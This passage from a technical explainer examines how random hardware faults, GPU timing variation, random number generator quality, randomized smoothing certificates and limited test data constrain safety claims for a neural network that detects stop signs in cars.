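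Networks mask faults for several reasons. A corrupted weight has no effect if the chip multiplies it by zero, and many networks produce a lot of zeros because they replace negative values with zero between layers. A small error in one of thousands of numbers hardly changes their sum. Only the final decision matters, so a fault that lowers a stop sign's score from 0.95 to 0.90 has no effect if the threshold is 0.5.

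The harmful exceptions change one number enormously or many numbers at once. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped single bits while six language models ran on a GPU. In one run, a flip in the top bit of a number's exponent turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in that position silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for flips in the lowest bits. In the grid that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, one faulty control signal could spread down a whole column, so faults in the upper rows did more damage.

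Across all bit positions, Chai and colleagues found abnormal outcomes in 21.7% of runs with a single flip, about 40 times the 0.55% above. Much of this gap arises because they counted every crash and every changed word, whereas a classifier's top answer can stay the same despite many small changes. With the stop-sign chip's 1,000 raw faults and 90% coverage, 0.55% would give 0.55 FIT, while 21.7% would give 21.7 FIT and exceed the ASIL D limit. Crashes are easier to detect than wrong answers, so one coverage figure shouldn't apply to both.

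The type of fault matters as well. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and held one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1. Running 63 small test programs took three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 detected errors or hangs. About half of the corrupted values were zeros. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary bit-flip errors involved a single bit. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes, which many software checks look for.

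Tools that flip one random bit therefore simulate permanent faults poorly. The zeros matter especially for the stop-sign network, because a fault that set its final probabilities to zero would make it miss every stop sign. Some of the zeros may come from the test set-up, though, because the output memory started out as zeros and a calculation that never ran left them unchanged. In a car, the same fault might leave the previous picture's answer in place.

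Transient and permanent faults also need separate percentages. A particle strike that spoils one picture delays braking by about a tenth of a second, as rounding can, but a permanent fault may spoil every picture until a mechanic replaces the chip. For this product, a sensible definition of a wrong output would cover the whole approach to a sign.

Beam tests can show whether the faults injected in simulation match those that radiation causes in real hardware. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a small network's accuracy stayed stable in the beam for about 20 minutes at a time, but it suddenly collapsed in two of six four-hour runs. The researchers suspect that the collapses came from faults other than the memory errors they had simulated.

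### Redundancy and its limits

A system can detect errors by doing each calculation twice and comparing the results, which doubles the computing resources needed. Doing it three times triples them, but also lets the system correct a single faulty result by taking the majority. According to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), ASIL D car components generally use "lockstep" processors, in which two cores run the same program with a short delay between them. The delay guards against a disturbance in the clock or power supply that affects both cores at once. *SafeLS* (2023) explains that two cores in exactly the same state could make exactly the same error, which the comparison would not detect.

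Duplicating a whole GPU is expensive, and partial protection leaves gaps in the units that schedule work and decode instructions. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023) describes these units as hard to protect with error-correcting codes or redundancy. They are also likely to age faster than the rest of the GPU because they are always active.

A checksum is cheaper. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and if **1** is a column of ones, then

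(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side gets the same totals with less computation, without calculating the product, so a mismatch reveals an error. The check needs a tolerance because of rounding, so it misses faults smaller than that tolerance. Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be about 10,000 times larger with 16-bit bfloat16 checksums than with single-precision checksums to be detected equally well. Their whole system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it applied the checksums to a sample of the operations.

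### Why the same calculation takes different times

At 30 pictures a second, the stop-sign network has 33 milliseconds for each picture. It performs much the same operations every time, but how long they take depends on the state of the hardware. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If another program has pushed the network's weights out of the cache, the chip has to fetch them from slower main memory. Programs also compete for main memory and the GPU.

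Some of this delay comes from scheduling. In *UrgenGo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a self-driving bus whose closed GPU driver software they could not alter. By changing when programs submitted their work, they cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with an existing scheduler. *DARIS* (2025) notes that running one network at a time makes timing more predictable but wastes capacity. Running networks singly also conflicts with another safety measure. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes a vote among several different networks, all of which need time on the GPU.

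*A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) defines the worst-case execution time as the longest a program can take for any valid input and any starting state of the hardware. Static analysis calculates an upper bound on this time from the code and a model of the hardware. It needs details of the chip that manufacturers often keep secret, and it has to assume the worst case for anything it can't determine. Industry often measures many runs instead, takes the longest time and adds a margin, such as 20%, but nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough.

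*FALCON* (2026) argues that GPU delays can be measured but not bounded. On a small NVIDIA GPU computer, the longest observed execution time kept rising as the researchers measured for longer. They moved the network to a chip with configurable circuits, where the main calculations take a fixed number of clock cycles, but the ordinary processor that feeds it still caused rare delays.

### Fitting a curve to the slowest runs

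Probabilistic timing analysis replaces the single worst case with a probability of exceeding each possible time. The most common method uses extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics about rare large values. Engineers choose a high threshold u, look only at the runs that took longer, and fit a curve to them. If a share q of all runs exceeds the threshold, the estimated probability of exceeding it by more than x is

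P(T > u + x) = q · (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here T is the execution time, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes q · e^(−x/σ). A negative ξ makes the curve end at a maximum time, and a positive ξ gives it a long tail of very slow runs.

As an invented example, suppose 1% of pictures take longer than a threshold of 24 milliseconds and σ is 0.8 milliseconds. The deadline of 33 milliseconds is 9 milliseconds above the threshold.

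| Shape ξ | Probability of missing the deadline, per picture | Frequency at 30 pictures a second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 (the curve ends at 32 ms) | Never |
| 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | About once in 71 hours |
| 0.1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | About once in 1.7 hours |

Of 10,000 measured pictures, only about 100 would exceed the threshold. The standard error of ξ would then be about 0.1, so the team could not tell these three cases apart. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) reports that choosing the type of curve in advance can produce unsafe estimates.

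*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applied the method to a radar system that tracks people's posture. It used 10,000 frames per configuration to estimate the time that one frame in a million would exceed. The fitted shape parameters were all negative, between −0.12 and −0.08. The estimated times were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds longer than those from a simpler method, which took the 99.9th-percentile time and added 5%. The paper calls the 5% margin conservative, but its own fit implies that more than one frame in a million would exceed the simpler estimate.

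### Do the tests represent the road?

The basic method assumes that execution times are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, although later versions allow some dependence. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) notes that these assumptions often fail in practice, though the method helps in some cases. Engineers can test whether the assumptions hold. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) does not use an extrapolated value as a timing estimate if the measurements are dependent or the curve fits badly.

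The main criticism is that the measurements may not represent the conditions in which the system will run. If the stop-sign team never tests a hot chip that slows itself down, or never runs the parking camera at the same time, no curve fitted to its measurements can account for those conditions. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean accept that there may be no single sample that represents every future situation. Their survey also mainly covers programs that run without interference from others, unlike those on a car's shared GPU.

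Supporters of the method have two replies. Hardware designers can build caches that place data at random, so that cache behaviour varies over the same range in tests and in later use. This doesn't help with other causes of delay, or with an off-the-shelf GPU that lacks such a cache. Reghenzani, Sciamanna and Fornaciari (2021), in *Run-time pWCET Estimation and Quality Monitoring*, propose monitoring the system in use and making a new estimate when it behaves unexpectedly. This seems useful, but the new estimate would come only after the first unexpected delay had happened on the road.

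An estimate that is sound for each run can also be misleading for several runs together if the runs depend on one another. *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that cycles through four paths, which take about 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. It runs four times in the first 200 units and takes priority over a second program, which needs 110 units in that period. The four runs use at least 92 units in total, so the second program cannot finish before time 202 and always misses its deadline. An engineer who treated the four runs as independent would calculate about a 25% chance that it finishes in time. Bozhko and colleagues propose a stricter definition of the probabilistic worst case, and they give a computer-checked proof that assuming independence is safe under it. An engineer still has to show that a given estimate meets the definition.

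The same risk applies to the stop-sign network. One late picture does little harm, but a background task that slows the GPU for half a second could make 15 pictures late in a row. Treating each delay as independent would make this seem practically impossible.

### Could a network's own errors have a rate?

A network's mistakes could be counted per billion hours, as hardware faults are. At the earlier rates of two stop signs an hour and one miss in 10,000, the network misses 200,000 signs per billion hours. If drivers catch 90% of these, 20,000 remain. That is 2,000 times the ASIL D limit, although the limit covers only random hardware faults.

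The 90% is harder to justify here than for a chip. A particle strike doesn't make a comparator less likely to work, but drivers may miss the same signs as the network, for example when a branch hides a sign from both the driver and the camera.

Testing a network on pictures with artificial fog or partly covered signs is similar to fault injection. But testers have no complete list of road conditions to sample from, as chip designers do for gates. Choosing the pictures is therefore closer to the problem of getting representative measurements in timing analysis. Testers could usefully copy timing analysts' practice of stating the test conditions and rejecting an estimate when its assumptions fail.

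Training variation resembles hardware faults least. The chance event happens once, during training, so it can't be averaged over operating hours. Suppose 5% of training runs produce a network that is dangerously bad in snow. All of the 100,000 cars carry the same frozen network, so there is a 5% chance that every car is dangerous in snow. If the fault affected cars independently, about 5,000 of them would be dangerous.

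## What rules do random number generators need?

Unlike particle strikes, which are physically random, the random choices in training come from a program, so engineers can repeat those choices exactly and write rules about them. Some networks also draw random numbers while they run, and a poor source of randomness can then make a safety guarantee false.

### How a program produces random numbers

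A pseudorandom number generator calculates numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting value. One of the oldest designs multiplies the current number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third:

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 7, the sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. It goes through every number from 0 to 15 before repeating, but odd and even numbers alternate, which a fair draw would hardly ever do. Generators used in practice work with much larger numbers, and their flaws are harder to spot.

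A generator's state is the set of values it stores between one number and the next. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, has a state of 624 integers. A seed is usually a single integer, which separate code expands into a full state. Philox, which PyTorch uses on GPUs, scrambles a counter with a simplified cipher. It can calculate the millionth number without calculating the ones before it, so thousands of threads can draw numbers at once.

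Both generators produce whole numbers that are all equally likely. Many uses need a bell curve instead, which takes a further step. One common method turns two random numbers u and v between 0 and 1 into

z = √(−2 ln u) · cos(2πv)

which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect generator gives the wrong noise if this step contains an error.

### Random numbers in a running network

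During training, the generator supplies the random choices, from splitting the data to dropout. Most networks need no random numbers after training, but two techniques use them by design.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on after training. The network processes the same picture perhaps 50 times, each time with different units switched off, and the spread of its answers is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If the stop-sign system warned the driver whenever the spread was large, a different random seed could change whether a borderline picture triggered a warning. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, so the team has to compare it with real errors anyway, and that comparison would also show if the generator had made the spread useless.

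*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee for randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most common answer. The guarantee is that this answer stays the same for every change to the picture below a certain size.

### From 10,000 noisy copies to a radius

In this invented example, the stop-sign team wants a guarantee for one picture. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the team adds independent noise to each value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.25. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies to find the likely majority answer, which is "stop". It then runs the network on 10,000 new noisy copies, and the answer is "stop" every time.

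The true probability of "stop" could still be slightly below 1. If it were p, the chance of 10,000 agreeing answers would be p multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The team allows a 0.1% chance of error, so its lower bound is the value of p at which that chance equals 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.9993

The guaranteed radius is then

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) = 0.25 × 3.20 = 0.80

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a share p of the bell curve below it.

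Changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The formula is based on the worst possible network, where every copy the network gets wrong lies in the direction of that move, behind a flat boundary 3.20 standard deviations away. A change of size 0.4 moves the cloud 1.6 standard deviations closer to this boundary, which lowers the probability of "stop" to 94.5%. The change must reach 0.80 to lower it to one half.

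The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A radius of 0.80 allows one pixel value to change by 204 of the usual 255 levels, or 1,000 values to change by about 6 levels each. If the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only about half a level. The guarantee could therefore cover a few faulty pixels, but it gives almost no assurance about fog, which changes nearly all of them.

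The guarantee also covers only the majority answer, so the car would have to run the noisy copies too. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an image with 100 copies, while the stop-sign network has 0.033 seconds. Their procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time required the method's main weakness. Extra copies also add little to the radius, which would rise only from 0.80 to 0.95 with 100,000 agreeing answers.

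### Which step fails when the noise is wrong

The lower bound depends on the copies being independent. If the generator repeated itself after 100 copies, only 100 of the 10,000 answers would be independent. The correct bound would then be 0.933 and the radius 0.38.

The radius formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of the stated width, equally in all directions. Suppose a programming error halves that width to 0.125 and the network still answers "stop" every time. The bound of 0.9993 is correct for the noise the program drew. But the team would report a radius of 0.80 when the correct value is 0.40, and running more copies would not reveal the mistake.

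Other kinds of noise are legitimate if the formula matches them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that guarantee regions of other shapes. Adjusting the noise to suit each picture is riskier. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that the proof compares the original and the changed picture under the same noise. Where the noise is added also matters. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) found that adding noise to a sound recording gives a different guarantee from adding it to features calculated from the recording. When reporting a radius for the stop-sign network, the team would likewise need to state whether it added the noise before or after shrinking the camera picture.

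Rounding can break the guarantee even if nobody has tampered with the generator. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a classifier for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although the classifier gave a different answer for an input only about 0.8 away. They designed this classifier to show the problem. For the ordinary image networks they tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same results as the standard one. But a supplier who wanted a false certificate could design a network the same way.

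### Two studies of randomness in machine learning

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested the effect of deliberately altering the generator. In the worst case, the reported radius for an image was 81 times the correct one, yet the network's accuracy changed so little that a user monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed. The attacker needs access to the software that supplies the random numbers. This is a strong assumption, but Dahiya and colleagues point out that the US National Security Agency once placed a weakness in a generator that companies used for encryption. They want standards written for machine learning, including tests of the distributions it uses.

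Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found no consensus on how to set seeds or which outside libraries to rely on. PyTorch normally takes an unpredictable seed from the operating system, JAX requires the user to supply one, and Keras by default starts from the same text every time. PyTorch also uses different generators on CPUs and GPUs. Most of the libraries check that a seed gives repeatable results, but few test whether samples meant to follow a normal distribution actually do.

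A fixed seed helps a team repeat its training, but noise that protects private data needs a seed that outsiders cannot guess. A single rule for all seeds would be wrong for one of these uses, so variety in the rules isn't necessarily a fault.

### Naming an algorithm and recording the seed

The simplest rule would require a named generator. For training, the choice matters little above a minimum quality. *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results* (Antunes, 2025) compared seven generators over 30 runs each. A very poor one reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from about 97.4% to 94.4%, while the others performed alike. A second digit program showed no significant difference between generators. The choice mattered more for a program that learned to balance a pole by trial and error. Its average score was 9 with the worst generator, about 72 with two mediocre ones, and 285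 to 328 with the four best.

Specifying a random number generator's name and seed doesn't fix the numbers it produces. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) started several versions of the Mersenne Twister from the seed 42, then from an identical full state. The table shows the first decimal number from each.

| Version of the Mersenne Twister | Same seed | Same full state |
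|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| Python | 0.63943 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, older interface | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, newer interface | 0.54199 | 0.37454 |
| PyTorch | 0.88227 | 0.88227 |

Python and the newer NumPy interface expand the seed differently, so copying the full state makes their numbers match. PyTorch still gives different numbers from the same state because it also converts the generator's integers into decimals in its own way. Those numbers may be just as random, but an assessor who used another library could not repeat the run.

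A rule on what to record should cover the library, its version, the function called and the type of processor, as well as the seed. The designers of the Mersenne Twister and Philox publish the numbers that their generators should produce from given starting states. An assessor can compare a library's output with these in seconds. This catches unintended differences, but only in the numbers compared.

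Recording the seed doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lucky one. For a smoothing certificate, a team could draw the noise with ten different seeds and report the largest radius, which would raise the chance of a false certificate from 0.1% to as much as 1%. The assessor can prevent this by picking the seed after the team has frozen the network and fixed the procedure.

### Why the cryptographic tests don't settle the matter

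The US standards body NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators used in cryptography. The tests check the raw bits for patterns, such as too many ones. They do not check the Gaussian noise that later code makes from those bits, which a smoothing certificate depends on.

The amount of data tested also matters. Some of the altered generators in Dahiya and colleagues' experiments passed the NIST tests on short streams. Three of the tests detected all of them with a million bits, but NIST's recommended minimum for those three is only 100 bits. A rule that required a pass without specifying the stream length would be easy to satisfy.

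Good generators also fail sometimes. In *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, Antunes (2025) ran a demanding set of tests called BigCrush on 896 streams from each of several generators. About 30% of the streams from well-regarded generators failed at least one test. BigCrush produces about 160 results per stream, and a perfect generator has a 0.2% chance of failing each, so it would average 160 × 0.002 = 0.32 failures per stream. The well-regarded generators averaged 0.32 to 0.38. If the results are independent, about 27% of streams from a perfect generator would fail at least one test.

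A rule that required generators to pass every statistical test would reject good ones and encourage developers to rerun the tests until they got a pass. Failing the same test every time is better evidence of a flaw than a single failure. The original Mersenne Twister consistently fails two tests in the BigCrush suite, yet networks trained with it did as well as those trained with the other good generators.

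Besides passing statistical tests, a cryptographic generator should prevent anyone without the seed from predicting its numbers. This is useful in a running car, where someone who could predict the noise might prepare a sign to exploit it. A cryptographic generator offers little benefit in ordinary training and is slower, so Opacus, a library for training on private data, leaves its own switched off by default. Generators are also sometimes mislabelled as cryptographic. Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64, NumPy's default generator, as cryptographically secure. Prabhu and colleagues say it is not, and they are right, because passing statistical tests doesn't make a generator unpredictable.

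### Testing the noise that reaches the network

The most direct rule for smoothing would require testing the noise itself, after all the conversions. Dahiya and colleagues suggest using several different tests to check whether about 100,000 values follow a bell curve, because no single test reliably caught every altered generator. The stop-sign team could easily run these before approval, but the tests wouldn't detect a later change to the software.

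Testing random numbers continuously slows training. With a tool that Prabhu and colleagues built to do this, one pass through the data took 132 seconds instead of 15. With only safe seeds and generators enforced, a pass took 22 seconds. The tool tests only 100 values at a time, too few to find a subtle distortion, and its threshold would flag about one in a hundred good samples. A car that drew noise for every image would therefore produce constant false alarms unless the rule required repeated failures.

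It may be better to use noise that is easier to trust. Voráček and Hein avoid the rounding problem by drawing noisy pixel values directly as whole numbers, with probabilities calculated to high precision. Their guarantee then requires only random bits that behave like independent fair coin tosses, which is much closer to what cryptographic generators are built to supply. When the same noise was reused for all images, the method took 9.87 seconds per certificate on small images, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. Drawing new noise for each image increased the time to 31.70 seconds.

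Reusing the noise keeps each certificate's chance of error at 0.1%, but the errors may no longer be independent. With or without reuse, up to ten of 10,000 pictures would have false certificates on average. With shared noise, one unlucky draw could make many certificates false at once, so a rule that permits reuse should require the team to repeat the certification with a second set of noise.

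## How far can data support a claimed failure probability?

The probability in a smoothing certificate comes from 10,000 noisy copies of one picture, which a program can generate at will. A claim about performance on the road needs a similar calculation, but it uses real stop signs, which the team has to find, record and label.

### No failures in n trials

If a network misses each sign with probability p, and one miss makes another no more likely, it gets through n signs without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a clean test, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

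(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. To claim at most one miss in 10,000, the stop-sign team therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the test has one miss, the bound is about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 encounters.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the network. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean, that people commonly misread a confidence level as the probability that the true value lies in the stated range. Here, the 95% means that a network that misses exactly one sign in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. Good networks often fail the same test. One that misses one sign in 30,000 has only a 37% chance of completing it without a miss.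 For a 90% chance, the developer needs a network that misses about one in 285,000.

The same rule applies to rates per hour, with hours in place of signs. The last column of the table uses the invented fleet from the first section, which has 100,000 cars, each driving 500 hours a year.

| Claimed limit | Clean driving needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 7 months |
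| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 60 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that it is infeasible to test ordinary software for long enough to confirm a very low failure probability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

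The requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Replaying recordings faster than real time shortens testing but doesn't reduce the number of recordings needed. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A stop-sign network also gets its important inputs rarely, at two signs an hour, so its tests would take little computing time. However, supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require six billion recorded approaches with known correct answers. Simulated approaches are easier to produce,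 but a bound derived from them holds only for the simulator's roads.

For aviation hardware, engineers instead measure the failure rates of parts and combine them to show that the system meets the limit. If two channels each fail about three times in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software at such low rates. Two neural networks trained with different seeds share many of their errors, so their failures are not independent.

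Repairing faults doesn't solve the problem with the calculation either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers fixed a program after each failure. By the 40th failure, testing had lasted 22 times as long as the average failure-free time achieved. By the 130th, it had lasted 70 times as long, because the common faults had gone and the rare ones took longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size. Retraining the stop-sign network can do the same, so the count of failure-free encounters should then restart from zero.

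### Thirty thousand pictures of 200 signs

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second and has each sign in view for five seconds collects 30,000 pictures from only 200 signs. If the network classifies every picture correctly, the rule of three appears to support a bound of one error in 10,000 pictures. But if the network tends to recognise a sign throughout the approach or miss it throughout, the data contain only 200 independent results, and the bound is 1.5% of signs.

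Most cases lie in between. A standard approximation for the number of independent pictures is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pictures per sign and ρ is the correlation between errors in two pictures of the same sign. With m = 150 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 pictures are worth about 400.

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from runs of errors. An isolated error depends on incidental pixel details, and the next picture is no more likely than usual to go wrong. Runs occur when the car is in conditions that were rare in training or are inherently difficult. They also undermine tracking software, which combines successive pictures and usually treats their errors as uncorrelated. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate per picture would make ten in a row practically impossible, but a single faded sign can cause such a run.

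Encounters can depend on one another too. If the test cars pass the same 50 signs every day for a year, the team learns about weather and traffic but hardly anything about other signs. Overall totals can also obscure conditions in which the system performs worse. If 300 of the 30,000 failure-free encounters took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is 1%, a hundred times the overall figure.

### Wrong labels and noisy cameras

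The team can count a miss only if it knows that a sign was there. Cima and colleagues note that annotators each label pictures slightly differently, so the "right answer" is itself a measurement. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and the network errs on one sign in 10,000. Over 30,000 encounters, the team would find about 33 disagreements between network and label, but the network would have caused only three of them.

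Checking 33 cases by hand is easy, but it can't reveal a sign that both the labeller and the network missed, because their answers agree. Both are most likely to miss signs half hidden by branches. If labellers overlook a fifth of the signs that the network misses, a test with no recorded failures supports a bound of 3.75/n instead of 3/n. The team can estimate that fraction only from an independent source, such as a survey of the route on foot.

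Sensors limit what any network can achieve. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel photograph in which a helicopter takes up a single pixel. More test data would give a more precise estimate of the resulting error rate but wouldn't lower it. The rate can also change as cameras age, so an error-free test with new cameras is weak evidence of how the network will perform with seven-year-old ones. Software that brightens dark pictures may hide the change, since a brightened picture can look normal and still contain less information.

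### Guarantees from the training data

Because labelled tests are expensive, researchers have looked for guarantees that use the training data. A generalisation bound has the form

true error ≤ training error + ε

and holds with a stated probability over the draw of the training set. The margin ε has to allow for the fact that the network adapted to these very examples. In classical theory it grows with the network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

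*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses a well-known version of the bound, in which the margin ε is roughly √(VC/n), where VC measures the network's capacity and n is the number of examples. Its example for deep learning has a VC of 100,000, so a margin of 10⁻⁵ needs about 10¹⁵ examples. With the same VC, the stop-sign team's 200,000 images give a margin of 0.7, which would allow the network to be wrong most of the time.

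EASA's *MLEAP*, a research project that Airbus Protect and two partners completed in 2024, tested several newer bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Many of the bounds that work for large networks apply only to a compressed or otherwise altered copy of the network.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, avoid that problem. Their method divides the input space into regions and calculates the margin from the number of examples in each. It gave meaningful bounds for all 30 ImageNet networks they tested, the largest with about 600 million weights. For one network with a measured error of 20%, the bound was 30%.

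Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get closer in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They use the numbers in a network's last hidden layer to classify each picture by its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. With features from a large pre-trained network, this classifier had an error of 20.9% on ImageNet, with a guaranteed maximum of 23.1%. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 0.9% and 1.4%.

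These figures are test results with a safety margin, based on about 10,000 labelled pictures held back for evaluation. They apply to the nearest-neighbour classifier, not to the pre-trained network's own answers. Even with no errors on 10,000 pictures, the formula would give 0.14%, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three. The formula gives a higher figure partly because it allows for trying seven versions of the classifier.

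For networks trained from scratch, Göring and colleagues add up three terms: the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, the disagreement between that classifier and the network, and the change in the network's predictions when a fifth of the training data is left out. The best guarantee on CIFAR-10 was 12.4%.

They also report guarantees under "distribution shift", on a newer collection called ImageNet-V2, where an error of 37.5% gave a bound of 43.0%. The wider margin is more simply explained by the small evaluation set than by the harder setting, to which they attribute it. They evaluated on 2,000 pictures, a fifth of the collection's 10,000, and putting 2,000 into their formula produces the whole margin. The guarantee also required labelled pictures from the new collection, so it gives no assurance about a shift that nobody has sampled yet. Like Than and Phan's, it assumes independent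 examples from the distribution that the network will meet.

### Is a dataset average a safety figure?

Delseny and colleagues wrote their white paper for DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme, with contributors from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, among others. They argue that an error rate over a dataset cannot serve "as is" as a safety indicator, because it describes the dataset rather than the real environment. Some of the arguments for this are easier to answer than others.

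The white paper converts a dataset's errors per picture into the failures per hour that a safety analysis needs. At one error in 1,000 pictures, a car that meets an obstacle every minute in a city would have 0.06 failures an hour, and a car that meets one an hour in the countryside would have 0.001. This conversion requires a count of the obstacles and treats each one as a single picture. In the first section's example of two laboratories, counting pictures and counting signs gave very different miss rates for the same network. The stop-sign team therefore has to count misses per approach, which it can't do with a collection of separate photographs.

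An average also gives equal weight to a missed pedestrian and a needless braking. Reporting the two rates separately solves this.

The mix of conditions is a bigger difficulty. In the table, all figures are invented.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of signs in the dataset | Share in a northern winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 50% |
| Night | 1 in 5,000 | 9% | 30% |
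| Snow | 1 in 200 | 1% | 20% |
| Average miss rate | | about 1 in 8,800 | about 1 in 920 |

The network is the same in both columns, yet the average differs almost tenfold. If the team publishes the rate for each condition, an assessor can recalculate the average for any region where the mix of conditions is known. This works only if the snow in the dataset resembles the snow on the road, and it can't account for conditions missing from the table.

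The white paper is too pessimistic about sample size. It calls the link from dataset to reality "practically intractable", citing the 10¹⁵ examples, but that number applies to a guarantee derived from training data. If a network of any size makes no errors on 300,000 pictures that were not used to train or select it, that result supports an error rate of 10⁻⁵. The paper's argument still holds for representativeness, because no formula can show that the test pictures resemble conditions on the road.

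The white paper also says that if a network's error rate is well above the acceptable risk, the system needs an independent way to filter out its mistakes. The stop-sign network would be in this position, so the car would need a way to tell, for each picture, whether to distrust the network's answer.

### Disagreement and calibrated scores

An ensemble flags a picture when its networks disagree, but this comes with no guarantee. When conditions shift, the networks may start to disagree, or they may all fail in the same way, as in the earlier snow-covered sign example. The team can find out which only by testing under the new conditions.

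Calibration makes a more definite promise. A network's scores are calibrated if, among many pictures with a score of 0.7, the answer is right for about 70%. The usual measure sorts pictures into groups by score and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where n_b is the number of pictures in group b. According to Cima and colleagues, a 2005 study found neural networks fairly well calibrated, but a 2017 study found that larger modern ones were not. Simple corrections exist. Platt scaling, for example, adjusts the scores to fit the results on held-out pictures.

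Calibration holds on average over pictures like the held-out ones. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) shows that predictions can be perfectly calibrated overall but wrong for particular inputs. For example, if five-sixths of the pictures with a score of 0.9 show dry roads, where the network is right 98% of the time, and the rest show rain, where it is right 50% of the time, the network is right 90% of the time overall. If half of the pictures with that score show rain in November, its accuracy on them falls to 74%.

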